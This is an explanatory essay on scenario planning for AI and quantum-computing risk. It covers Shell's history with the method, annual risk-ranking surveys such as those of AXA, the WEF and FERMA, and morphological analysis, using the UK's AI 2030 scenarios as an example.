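# Scenario exercises for AI and quantum risk, including artificial general intelligence by a given date

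## What a scenario is, and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict well. A team describes several ways events could unfold, and an organisation's leaders ask what they would do in each. Military analysts in the United States used the method in the 1950s, and oil companies adopted it around 1970. Risk managers' associations, insurers, governments and research institutes now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing. Many of them regularly run foresight exercises, in which staff and outside experts gather signs of change, build scenarios from them and work out the consequences for decisions. Some of these scenarios include a date. In one common type, artificial general intelligence arrives by 2030; in another, a quantum computer breaks the encryption that banks and governments depend on.

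Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. A system that outplays every human at chess, or writes better software than most engineers, is not AGI unless it also matches people across most of the work that an economy pays for. Other definitions set the bar higher or lower, which moves the date of AGI by years, and there is no agreed test for whether it has been achieved.

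A quantum computer calculates with qubits, physical systems that can hold combinations of 0 and 1. This lets it solve a few kinds of problem, such as factoring very large numbers, much faster than ordinary computers can. The public-key cryptography that protects web traffic, payments and software updates is secure only if factoring, or a related problem, is too slow to be practical. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves both problems quickly. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to run this kind of attack on the keys in wide use today, which would let an attacker read encrypted messages and forge signatures. The arrival of such a machine does have a test, which is whether it can recover a key. There is also a known remedy called post-quantum migration, in which organisations replace the vulnerable cryptography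 with methods that experts believe will resist quantum computers.

### A bank asks about 2030

Suppose a bank's board asks its risk department what happens if AGI arrives by 2030. The department can approach that question in several ways, and it can easily do one kind of analysis and report it as another.

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in a form that anyone can later score against events. "The chance that AGI exists by the end of 2030 is 20 per cent" is a forecast (the figure is invented). A common scoring rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 20 per cent would score 0.2² = 0.04 if 2030 ended without AGI and 0.8² = 0.64 if AGI had arrived. One score is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy,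 but a forecaster who answers hundreds of questions builds up a record.

A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test plans and not offered as a prediction. A bank might assume that AGI arrives by 2030 and work out what could follow. In one such scenario, law firms and accountants cut staff and give up office space, and the landlords who borrowed against those offices fall behind on their loans. Customers with good salaries and large mortgages are among the first to lose their jobs. Even if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the scenario may still have been useful if it led the bank to notice that its office loans and its safest-looking mortgages could fail together. In a film that Shell publishes about its scenario work, the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt says that scenario planning is about how people make decisions now, and that perhaps the worst temptation is to think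 it is about the future.

The word "if" in the board's question matters because without it the scenario becomes a forecast with no probability attached. A forecast can also contain an "if" (for example, a 60 per cent chance that office rents halve within three years of AGI), but nobody can score such a forecast unless AGI arrives.

Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, comes before anyone writes a scenario. The bank might track how much of its own software AI tools write, or how many junior analysts its competitors hire. In a stress test, which comes after the scenario is written, the department runs a plan, a policy or the balance sheet through it to see where it fails. To do that, the department has to put numbers on the story, perhaps a 40 per cent fall in office values and a doubling of mortgage defaults, and calculate whether the bank's capital would survive.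 In a tabletop game, executives take roles such as chief executive, regulator or large depositor, and respond to events that an umpire feeds them. A simple stress test holds the bank's behaviour fixed, whereas a game lets it vary and so can reveal, for instance, that two departments each expected the other to call the regulator.

*Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018), however, found that scholars admit to considerable confusion about what the word means. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) separates scenario development, the writing of the stories, from scenario planning, the whole study around them, and notes that a narrower definition would keep the word "scenario" for the stories alone. By that definition, "AGI by 2030" is only the premise of a scenario, and someone still has to write the story.

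### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

A possible future breaks no law of nature or logic. A plausible future is also one that informed people can trace from its causes without finding a step they can refute. A probable future is one people would bet on, and a preferred future is one they want. For the bank, a possible future is that AGI appears next month and parliament nationalises every lender in response. A plausible one is that AGI arrives in 2030 and the bank's corporate clients adopt it unevenly over a decade. The probable future is whatever the bank's economists rate most likely. In the preferred future, AGI cuts the bank's costs without affecting its borrowers' salaries, and planners tend to write that future into the business plan without saying so.

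Wilkinson and Kupers, two former Shell employees, describe three traditions of scenario work in *Living in the Futures* (2013), their history of the practice at the oil company. American practitioners came to attach likelihoods to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what should happen. Shell's planners did neither and wanted scenarios to be plausible above all. Practitioners still dispute whether Shell was right to leave probabilities out.

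Plausibility is a loose standard, though. Pierre Wack, the French planner who made Shell's scenarios famous, at first let his team consider anything that logical argument could not rule out, which left too many candidates. A stricter standard creates a different problem, because people judge plausibility by what they already believe. Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios* warns against stopping at the most plausible cases, since many real sequences of events seem plausible only because they happened. A board of bankers that finds AGI by 2030 implausible may be reflecting its own experience, as may a board of AI engineers that finds any later date implausible.

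### Risk and deep uncertainty

Planners accept such a loose standard because firmer ones are not always available. A bank that lends to 100,000 households has decades of records on how many default, and can set money aside accordingly. The bank faces risk, meaning that it knows the possible outcomes and their approximate probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, he stressed that businesses need to turn uncertainty into manageable risk.

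Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. AGI by 2030 is an example. There are no past cases from which to estimate a probability, and informed people give dates decades apart. They also disagree about whether the result would be a boom, mass unemployment or something that banks' models do not include. A quantum computer large enough to threaten cryptography is an intermediate case. Experts disagree about when it would arrive, but they know which cryptographic methods would fail.

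Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that Shell's managers routinely decided whether to stake $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling without knowing what lay underground, yet could do nothing with his early scenarios. He concluded that for drilling they had geological theory, comparable rock structures and familiar ways of spreading the loss, while his scenarios gave them only uncertainty, with no basis for judgement. A better scenario does not convert deep uncertainty into risk, but it can give managers a structure to reason with. Even that is hard to do well. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, a review of the scenario method under these conditions, identifies weaknesses in how it deals with bias and with the way people frame a problem.

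### Kahn, Wack and the years before the oil shock

Herman Kahn worked in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could end in very different ways. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), his scenarios resembled the synopsis of a play or film, and Kahn insisted that they were hypothetical. In the 1960s he founded the Hudson Institute, where two corporate planners, Ian Wilson of General Electric and Wack, sought him out.

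Millett holds that Wilson and Wack changed the meaning of "scenario" from a sequence of events to a state of the world at some future date, however the world got there. Wilkinson and Kupers describe almost the opposite practice at Shell, where the logic of the story matters more than what happens at its end date. Both meanings are still in use, and the difference matters for AGI because a description of 2030 alone doesn't show a bank any earlier points at which it could act.

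Shell had its own reasons to listen to Kahn. Since 1965 it had planned with a computer system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue, but its long-range studies suggested that oil would shift from a buyers' to a sellers' market. Wack first tried scenarios at the company's French subsidiary, where he combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the liberalisation of French oil policy, to produce four futures. The result was neat, but he thought it gave decision-makers little help. In 1971, top management found four worldwide scenarios similarly unhelpful.

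Wack's team asked how much oil each exporting country had and how much revenue it could usefully spend. By Wack's reckoning, no country had plenty of both, so none had both the means and the motive to keep raising output as fast as consumers wanted. Saudi Arabia had the reserves but could not usefully spend the extra revenue, while Indonesia could have spent it but had too little oil. Wack called facts of this kind predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, when heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people in cities downstream can work out how many days the water will take to reach them.

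In September 1972 Shell's team presented six scenarios in two families. In one family the oil supply broke down, and private companies, governments or nobody found a solution. The other family assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and the team wrote it to show managers what they would have to believe for that to happen. One of its scenarios required three very unlikely things at once. Explorers had to make huge finds in every oil province, though Shell's own staff gave each province only about a 30 per cent chance. Exporters had to willingly drain their fields for cash that would lose value to inflation. And no war or accident could occur while the world had no spare capacity. The team used this exercise to challenge Shell's existing business plan. A bank could do the same with its own plan by listing everything that must be true about AI for it to meet its 2030 targets.

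### What Shell foresaw

In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab exporters imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled. The story that Shell foresaw this persists. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that one of Shell's scenarios "anticipated" the price rise, and Mechanical Dolphin's *This is Wack* quotes a line from The Economist that credits Wack's work with anticipating two oil shocks.

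Wack's own article supports a narrower claim, that Shell foresaw a disruption but not its timing. The 1972 scenarios put the disruption in 1975, because a price agreement that companies and exporters had signed in Teheran came up for renegotiation that year, but the war caused it sooner. Wack wrote that when the team prepared the 1973 scenarios, it knew a disruption would come but not how soon, how high the price would go or how the various players would react. The magazine's introduction likewise credits Shell's managers with readiness for the eventuality, "if not the timing".

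Documents from the period narrow the claim further. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, reports that the highest oil price in Shell's scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who became the company's chief economist a year later, writes that he had privately guessed $10 to $12 and that the actual rise matched his expectations. If so, the book's highest price was between half and two-thirds of the real one, though his recollection of his own guess after fifty years should be treated with some caution. He also dates "the Rapids", the team's image for the turbulence ahead, to a planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo, whereas Wack attaches it to the scenarios of 1973. Jefferson's date has some archival support. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, illustrates Wack's talk of September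 1972 with a drawing of a branching river from that same 1974 book.

Turnbull notes that other oil companies besides Shell warned governments of shortages, and *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a 1967 BP study that foresaw a squeeze on supply. Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the Shell team. Although they plainly admire the method, they have no solid example of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did, and they call the story about the 1970s oil crises "mythology".

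Foresight would have been of little use to Shell unless its managers acted on it. According to Wack, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres did so in the months after the 1972 presentations. Shell (2013) claims that the 1973 scenarios gained it billions of dollars from refineries and installations that it sold or chose not to replace. That figure is the company's own, and it can't be checked against how Shell would have done without scenarios. Turnbull, who worked through Wack's papers, does conclude that the scenarios influenced the company.

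On this evidence, Shell's planners identified the pressure behind the shock but missed its date, and the highest price they considered was far too low. That precedent counts against tying a scenario to a particular year. Wack partly addressed this problem in 1973 by adding two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five and fifteen years late, and using them to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too soon. A bank preparing for AGI in 2030 could likewise measure how much it would regret its preparations if AGI came in 2035 or 2045. It would also have to consider arrival in 2028, because Shell's phantom scenarios covered only delay and the real shock came two years ahead of the 1972 schedule.

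### From Shell to consultancies and governments

Ted Newland, Wack's closest associate at Shell, told Millett that he did not see how other kinds of company could use the method, because the Shell scenarios depended so heavily on the team's knowledge of oil.

The method still spread. Wilson moved to SRI International, a research institute in California, whose planners worked so closely with Shell's that the two groups later argued over who had originated the method. Peter Schwartz learned it at SRI, ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and in 1988 co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that trained leaders of the world's largest companies in scenario work. The consultancy promoted the two-by-two matrix, which combines two uncertainties to produce four futures. Wilkinson and Kupers point out that the matrix was never central to Shell's practice, and it closely resembles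 the exercise that had disappointed Wack in France.

Scenarios reached governments partly through former and seconded oil-company employees, who introduced them into Edward Heath's administration in Britain during the energy crisis, as Turnbull shows from government archives. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development took them up in the same period. A US government report of about 2003, which Wilkinson and Kupers cite, estimated that 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed followed the Shell process or derived from it. In a survey by the consultancy Bain, 65 per cent of companies expected to use scenario planning in 2011. Scenario planning is mandatory in some cases, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, the introduction to a journal's special issue.

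## How organisations run a foresight exercise every year

Scenario planning became routine as it spread beyond the oil industry, and many organisations now repeat an exercise every year. Most of these exercises begin with a list of worries, and only some go on to develop scenarios. A bank that wants to know what AGI by 2030 would mean for it can use the published exercises as an inexpensive source of ideas. How much it can conclude from them depends on who took part and how each topic got onto the list.

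### From the commission to the next edition

The Federation of European Risk Management Associations (FERMA) brings together national associations of corporate risk managers. It set up a Foresight Committee in 2024 and published the committee's first report, *NEXT* (for "New EXposure Trends"), in May 2025. FERMA wanted to help companies look further ahead and, according to the foreword, to establish risk managers as leaders in foresight. A bank's board would have a narrower purpose. Before inviting anyone to take part, the board would do well to write that purpose down as a question, such as "Which of our loans depend on salaries that AI could cut by 2030?"

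The committee had eight members. FERMA recruited five from outside: the head of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the chief executive of Mantix, a professor who sits on several boards, a disputes lawyer and a consultant on corporate defence. The other three were FERMA's president, its chief executive and the board member who took the chair. Members did not have to agree. That rule was sensible because groupthink and a preference for consensus over critical evaluation are among the reasons companies neglect long-term risks, according to the release that launched the report (FERMA, 2025). A bank that filled its panel only with its own executives would have the same problem with groupthink, and no outsiders to correct it.

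The panel then needs early signs of change to work from, and FERMA's chapter *Overcoming short-termism and bias in risk management* suggests looking for them in research papers, patents, expert opinion and trend databases. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, draws on its own staff for its yearly SONAR report. Underwriters and other employees post observations on an internal platform, and a specialist team decides which ones to write up.

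Scanning produces far more signals than anyone can study, so organisations have to sort them. The European Union's food safety agency (EFSA, 2026) divided one list of eleven signals into three groups. It set aside one, about banning genetically modified wildlife. It was still analysing four, including quantum technologies and "AI-amplified trust", and had already acted on six, including AI-designed proteins in food and animal feed. EFSA also recorded the source of each signal. It took quantum technologies from the World Economic Forum, which runs its own foresight exercise. Some of the apparent agreement between exercises therefore arises because one takes signals from another, so a bank that finds quantum technologies on both lists should count them as one signal.

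FERMA's committee chose four trends for the next ten years (geopolitical shifts, technological acceleration, climate change and human capital) and deliberately left them unranked. North American actuaries, by contrast, essentially hold a vote. Their 19th Annual Survey of Emerging Risks, dated January 2026, listed 17 risks and had 350 respondents.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) combines a survey of experts with themes chosen by its editors. According to Capacity4dev's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), a summary on a European Commission website, the forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts about 2026, the years to 2028 and the decade to 2036. It then analysed six themes at length. The chapter "Quantum leaps" covers risks to cryptography and rivalry between states, and "AI at large" covers the forum's long-term concerns about AI in labour markets, societies and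 armed forces. Choosing themes separately from the survey lets the editors cover subjects that the average respondent does not yet worry about.

The organisation then has to decide who writes the report and who signs it. The chair of the Foresight Committee and FERMA's president signed the foreword to *NEXT*, so the association backed a text whose contributors could hold different views. The World Economic Forum states that it alone produces its report, and thanks the insurance broker Marsh and the insurer Zurich for "invaluable" input and guidance. Both companies make money from concern about risk, though that doesn't show that they distorted anything. A bank has a similar conflict of interest if the department buying AI systems can edit the AI scenario, so the board's risk committee is better placed to give final approval.

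The period between editions is the least visible part of the cycle. FERMA intended the recommendations to guide its own work in 2025 and to start discussions inside its members' companies. It also called the report the first of many, but in mid-April 2026, eleven months after the launch, its news page listed no second edition. During those months FERMA had named the committee's chair as its next president and appointed a new chief executive. These changes may have nothing to do with the lack of a second edition, but an exercise that depends on a few busy people can easily be postponed or skipped.

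FERMA published its *Global Risk Manager Survey Report 2026* with the accountancy firm PwC in October 2026. The survey is separate from *NEXT* and covers "AI use", a much broader subject than AGI. The 2025 launch release for *NEXT* gave AI, automation and biotechnology as examples of technological acceleration, but mentioned neither AGI nor quantum computing.

### What a ranking of worries measures

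Insurers and consultancies run similar surveys. The French insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), now in its thirteenth year, draws on an Ipsos poll of 4,345 people in 62 countries and regions whom AXA classes as experts, and 24,000 members of the public in 19 countries. The research and advisory company Gartner surveys senior risk and audit executives every quarter, and IT-Online's *Information integrity passes geopolitics as the top risk* (2026) reports the results for the first quarter of 2026. AI ranks high in most of these surveys, though its rank varies by period and respondent group.

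| Exercise | Who answered | Period | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXA, experts | 4,345 people, mostly AXA staff | Next 5 to 10 years | 1st of 20 |
| AXA, public | 24,000 adults | Next 5 to 10 years | 2nd of 20 |
| World Economic Forum | Over 1,300 experts | To 2028 | 30th |
| World Economic Forum | Over 1,300 experts | To 2036 | 5th |
| FERMA | Risk managers | Short term | In the top five |
| FERMA | Risk managers | Medium term | 1st |
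| FERMA | Risk managers | Long term | In the top five |
| Gartner | 337 executives | Emerging risks, early 2026 | 1st, as "information integrity" |

The two World Economic Forum rankings come from the same survey, in which AI placed 30th among short-term risks and 5th among long-term ones. *WEF upozorava*, in the Croatian business magazine Lider, wrongly presented them as a jump from 30th to 5th within a single year. Respondents expected AI to do more harm later than sooner, and a bank could reasonably conclude that many of them would find AGI more credible as a subject for 2036 than for 2028. Even that goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since a person can worry about AI in 2036 without expecting AGI.

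A risk's high place in a ranking shows only that respondents chose it over others on the list. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026) explains that AXA's respondents rank five risks out of twenty by their potential impact. If every respondent picks five, the average risk appears on 5/20, or 25 per cent, of the ballots, however worried people are. If AI rose from 40 to 50 per cent of ballots (invented figures), the other nineteen risks would lose ten percentage points between them, even if nobody had become less worried about any of them. AI could also move up a place because a risk above it lost support. The ranking can't show whether overall concern has grown, so AXA has to ask about that separately. In 2026, 95 per cent of its experts said that crises had become more frequent in recent years.

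L'ADN reports that 89 per cent of AXA's experts, nearly 3,900 people, work for the company, and that AXA revised both the panel and the list of risks in 2026. These changes weaken the evidence for the year's headline result, the rise of "AI and big data" from fourth place to first. Experts in Europe still put geopolitical instability first and AI third, behind climate change. If the new panel contained a smaller share of Europeans, AI would have risen without anyone changing their answer. AXA's nationally representative public sample is better evidence of a real shift. AI moved from seventh place to second in that sample, although the revised list affects this comparison too.

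A rank is also a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. AXA's experts raised AI from fourteenth place to fourth in 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and kept it in fourth place until 2025. They had responded to the arrival of a new kind of product, but their ranking barely reflected the large improvements in AI systems that followed.

People who choose "AI" in these surveys may also mean different things by it. Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026) reports that 34 per cent of those who chose AI in the AXA survey pointed to human rights, bias and the misuse of data. Jobs came next, with 28 per cent of the experts and 30 per cent of the public, followed by the difficulty of explaining an AI system's decisions. All of these problems already exist and would remain if AGI never arrived. Gartner's leading risk in early 2026, information integrity,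 concerns companies that rely on AI for decisions without clear rules on transparency. A chief risk officer who shows the board these rankings as evidence about AGI by 2030 is misreading what the surveys measured.

Averages can also hide disagreement. In recent editions the World Economic Forum has asked respondents to score the severity of each risk from 1 to 7. If ten people all give AI a 4, the average is 4, but it is also 4 if five people give it a 1 and five give it a 7. The first group sees AI as a moderate problem, while half the second group expects little harm and half expects a catastrophe. The second pattern is closer to how informed people disagree about AGI. The bank should prepare differently in the two cases, so the spread of the answers would be more useful to it than the rank.

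Another reason quantum computing places low in this sort of vote is that people rank worries by the harm they expect within the period, whereas a bank needs to know how soon it must start work. Replacing cryptography takes years, so a bank may have to decide now how to prepare for a quantum computer that arrives in the 2030s, even if voters rank that risk below wars and recessions.

### From a ranking to a scenario

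A ranking doesn't show how one risk could lead to another. It can put AI first and a property slump ninth without anyone having asked whether AI could cause the slump, and that link is what matters to the bank. FERMA recommends several tools for finding such links. One is the futures wheel, in which a team writes an event in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and their consequences in further rings. FERMA's example has AI adoption in finance at the centre.

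The bank could redraw its story about office loans and mortgages as a wheel, with the job cuts in the first ring and the defaulting landlords further out. It could also add effects that the story missed. For example, graduates who cannot find a first job put off buying a home, and the bank then earns less from new mortgages. The wheel connects entries that a ranking keeps apart and gives the risk department something to measure, but it is not a full scenario because it has no dates and does not show how anyone reacts.

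FERMA illustrates each of its four trends with a two-by-two matrix, the format that Wack had found of little help in France, giving sixteen futures in all. But FERMA describes the trends as interconnected, and one future from each matrix can be combined in 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 ways, too many to write up as stories. Some combinations still matter. If AGI arrived during a trade war, for example, the bank might lose access to the AI systems its competitors were using, and someone would have to consider the technology and geopolitics matrices together to see that risk.

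Gartner advises companies facing geopolitical uncertainty to define the issue, identify the forces behind it, write scenarios in a matrix and work out what each would mean. Its advice goes further towards decisions by also telling them to draw up an action plan, starting with the highest-priority scenario, and name early-warning triggers for later action. In Gartner's scheme, the ranking only helps to choose the issue at the start.

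### Whether a year is the right interval

Running the exercise every year has practical advantages. Boards approve budgets and strategies once a year, so a foresight exercise that reports a month or two beforehand may influence them. Outside experts will usually give up a few days a year, but far fewer would do so every month. With a fixed date, the organisation also has to look at slow risks in years when nothing alarming has happened.

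Repeating an exercise also lets an organisation compare results between years. Among AXA's experts who chose AI as a leading risk, 7 per cent thought in 2023 that the authorities were well prepared for it, 11 per cent thought so in 2025 and 9 per cent in 2026. Confidence changed little over three years in which the EU adopted its AI Act, and no single edition could have shown this. AXA's changes to its panel make the series less reliable than it looks, so an organisation that wants to compare years should keep some questions, and preferably some respondents, the same.

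The main objection is that the answers go out of date. Just before a new edition appears, the age of the latest published answers equals the time taken to publish them plus the interval between editions. AXA finished its fieldwork on 24 June 2026 and published on 13 October, a little over three and a half months later. If the next edition appears a year after that, the 2026 answers will be almost sixteen months old by the time they are replaced. AXA also cautions that events during the six weeks of fieldwork may have influenced respondents, including tension in the Middle East, fear of Ebola and hantavirus, and heatwaves in western Europe. The severe fires and droughts of July and August happened after the fieldwork ended, so the answers don't reflect them.

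RAND argued in an April 2026 report that yearly assessment is too slow if AI with transformative capabilities arrives in the late 2020s. A bank that completes its first exercise in autumn 2026 and repeats it every autumn will complete four more by the end of 2030, the last of them too late to change much. If such AI arrived in mid-2028, the bank would have time for only one more, in 2027. RAND's argument depends on an early date, which many forecasters dispute, but the bank has to choose its timetable before it can know who is right.

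When publication is slow, publishing sooner, even in rougher form, helps outside readers more than holding the exercise more often. The UK government made its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, a delay of at least fifteen months. If it had made new scenarios every month with the same delay, outside readers would still have seen only scenarios that were at least fifteen months old.

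Gartner's quarterly survey is much faster, with results in the press about six weeks after the quarter ends. It also picked up a change that a yearly survey could have missed. IT-Online's *Low growth seen as a top risk* (2026) reported that a weak economy was the top risk in both the third and fourth quarters of 2025. Three months later, it was no longer among the top risks, and information integrity was first.

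Some of that movement may be noise, however. Gartner had 367 respondents in the earlier quarter and 337 in the later one. Suppose 30 per cent of executives name a given risk and their opinions do not change. Even with random samples, chance alone could shift the reported share between the two quarters by up to about seven percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.21/367 + 0.21/337) ≈ 0.068, the usual 95 per cent margin). Risks whose shares are closer than that can change places by chance, so a board that revised its strategy after every such change would mostly be responding to differences in who answered the survey.

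Larger swings deserve more attention. The World Economic Forum also publishes a yearly report on cybersecurity, for which it surveyed 804 people in August and September 2025. Computer Weekly's *Business leaders see AI risks and fraud outpacing ransomware, says WEF* reports that the share most concerned about attackers' growing AI capabilities fell from 47 to 29 per cent in a year, while the share most concerned about data leaks through AI rose from 22 to 34 per cent. Two yearly surveys can't show whether opinion changed steadily or within a few weeks, and a bank that had trained its staff for the previous year's main worry would have learned of the change late.

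Supervisors and economists already work to shorter timetables. ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor, published the year's second *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026) in September. Each issue uses the same categories, marks each one with a colour for the current level of risk and an arrow for its direction, and gives an outlook for the coming quarter. It can also cover newly urgent risks, which in September included frontier AI and systemic cyber risk. At Moody's Analytics, the economics team produces risk scenarios every month, according to Insurance Times. Monthly updates are easier for economic scenarios than for AGI scenarios, because a team can put new price and employment figures into an existing model, whereas a new AGI scenario may need a different story.

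An organisation can also choose triggers in advance, such as an AI system completing a month-long software project unaided, and review its scenarios whenever one occurs. This avoids unnecessary meetings, but it misses developments that nobody thought to list. A yearly exercise helps guard against this because the panel meets regardless of the triggers and can notice what they left out.

For AI, the bank would do best to put different parts of the work on different schedules. It could convene the full panel and rewrite its scenarios once a year, when outsiders are available and the board is ready to listen. A small team could check a handful of indicators each quarter, using the same definitions every time, and call the panel back early if a trigger occurred. The quarterly check might take a few days of staff time, a small effort if AGI turns out to be decades away. A yearly review is easier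 to defend for quantum computing, because the bank already knows which remedy it needs and most of the work between reviews is carrying it out.

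## How a set of scenarios is built

A risk panel can easily list thirty yes-or-no uncertainties about AI, which together allow more than a billion futures. Nobody could write a story for each, so the panel has to choose a few. It can keep only two uncertainties and write up all four combinations. Or it can use morphological analysis, keeping more uncertainties, listing every combination of their values and discarding those that contradict themselves. The arithmetic is simple either way, and most of the difficulty lies in the judgements before and after it.

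### Two axes and four futures

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which studies rights such as privacy and equal treatment, wanted to explore how they might fare by 2040. According to FRA's *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*, its team looked for trends and weak signals, then built scenarios around two dimensions. The EU's overall standing could be strong or weak, and global relations could be collaborative or hostile. Combining these gives four futures (the one-line descriptions here are illustrations, not FRA's).

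| | Collaborative world | Hostile world |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong EU** | The EU helps write shared rules for trade and AI | The EU arms itself and builds its own technology |
| **Weak EU** | Member states follow rules that others wrote | Member states make separate deals with rival powers |

FRA held a workshop for 35 experts from EU institutions, national human rights bodies, universities and civil society. The experts named the forces behind change, refined the logic of the scenarios and checked that the stories were consistent. One story, "Europe United in Peace", clearly belongs in the corner with a strong EU and a collaborative world. In it, climate disasters, economic collapse and wars over resources strike between 2030 and 2032. EU countries share their debts and manage resources together, and their success persuades other regions to cooperate too. By the 2040s, EU treaties treat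 ecosystems as legal persons, while people still argue over whether AI agents should be too.

Very little of this follows from the two axes. A strong EU in a collaborative world could also be a rich trading power with no interest in the legal rights of rivers. FRA notes that the EU in its scenario may be less dominant economically, which another team might have called weak. A team therefore needs to define the ends of each axis before writing.

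FRA published five scenarios, although two axes with two ends each give only four combinations. The fifth must either share a combination with another scenario or fall somewhere between the ends, so the four combinations alone can't distinguish it. FARSIGHT, the magazine of the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, used a very similar pair of axes, European cohesion and global collaboration, and produced four scenarios.

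The method works best when the two uncertainties are independent. If a hostile world tends to push EU countries together, the scenario that combines a weak EU with a hostile world is less plausible. A good writer can usually invent a story for it anyway, and the four scenarios then look equally plausible to readers.

The choice of axes matters even more, because a factor left off them can differ between scenarios only by accident. FRA explored its findings within existing EU scenarios, including four on the EU's global standing in 2040 from *Reference Foresight Scenarios*, published by the European Commission's Competence Centre on Foresight. FRA's own axes stay close to that subject. A team that had started from court cases might have asked whether governments obey judges, and its four futures would have looked quite different. If a bank chose the date of AGI and the state of world trade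 as its axes, its grid would omit how quickly its clients adopt AI, on which its office loans depend.

### Morphological analysis, with AI and quantum computing as an example

Morphological analysis lets a team keep more than two factors. With n factors and k possible values for each, there are kⁿ combinations, which soon become too many to judge one by one. Analysts instead take two factors at a time and check whether each pair of values could hold in the same future. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of factors and k² pairs of values for each, so this takes k²n(n − 1)/2 checks.

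A bank worried about both AI and quantum computing might ask four questions about 2030:

- Does AGI exist?
- Does a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exist?
- Have the bank's main suppliers finished their post-quantum migration?
- Does AI do most of the paid work in the economy?

Four questions with two answers each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. There are 6 pairs of questions, each with 4 pairs of answers, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of answers to check. One pair looks contradictory almost by definition, since AI can hardly do most paid work if AGI doesn't exist, though someone could object that AI might take over most work by being cheap rather than good. The other two questions can be answered in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, so ruling out this pair removes 4 combinations and leaves 12.

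Suppose a panel member then argues that AGI would quickly work out how to build a quantum computer, so AGI can't exist without one. Ruling out AGI without a quantum computer removes another four combinations and leaves eight. In every remaining future with AGI, the bank also faces a machine that can break its older encryption, so it can no longer test its plans against AGI alone. This ban removes as many combinations as the first, but it rests on a guess about engineering.

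| Factors and values | Combinations | Pairwise checks | Removed by one forbidden pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 factors, 2 values | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 factors, 2 values | 32 | 40 | 8 |
| 9 factors, 2 values | 512 | 144 | 128 |
| 6 factors, 5 values | 15,625 | 375 | 625 |

Forbidden pairs can overlap, so two of them may remove fewer than twice as many combinations as one. The method is practical because the number of checks grows far more slowly than the number of combinations. At two minutes each, a panel could check 375 pairs in twelve and a half hours, whereas 15,625 whole combinations would take more than 500. However, pairwise checks miss contradictions that appear only among three factors. A bank may be able to afford any two of three projects but not all three, and checking two at a time would not show this.

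### The UK's 2023 scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method in 2023 to prepare AI scenarios for an international AI safety summit that November. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes four stages and acknowledges that the team worked quickly, so some evidence or perspectives may be missing. More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government contributed through workshops and peer review.

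The team started with 27 uncertainties. Two values for each would have given about 134 million combinations, so the team grouped them under five critical uncertainties and described two extreme outcomes for each:

- **Capability:** gradual improvement under human oversight, or an early form of AGI that can set its own goals.
- **Access:** control by large technology companies, or a market open to start-ups and open-source developers.
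- **Safety:** safeguards that keep pace with AI, or safeguards that fall behind.
- **Use:** AI that is a small part of daily life, or one that people and businesses use everywhere.
- **Geopolitics:** more international cooperation, or more conflict.

Grouping several factors on one axis makes the problem manageable, but it links factors that could vary separately. For example, the open end of the access axis also has lower computing requirements, so a future in which open models need enormous computing power fits neither end. GO-Science calls the two-ended axes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that it needed to narrow the choice.

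The team put the developments it considered more certain into the background of all five stories, much as Wack had done with his predetermined elements. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, would keep improving, and a few companies would probably stay at or near the front.

GO-Science's team started with five factors, each with two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. It compared each extreme with those of the other factors, which takes 40 checks, and eliminated the combinations it found particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. If the team eliminated combinations only by ruling out pairs of extremes, it ruled out at least four pairs, because ruling out three can't leave exactly 13 combinations but ruling out four can. GO-Science's account of its method gives the totals but doesn't name the pairs, so an outsider can't tell whether the team relied on definitions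 or on guesses.

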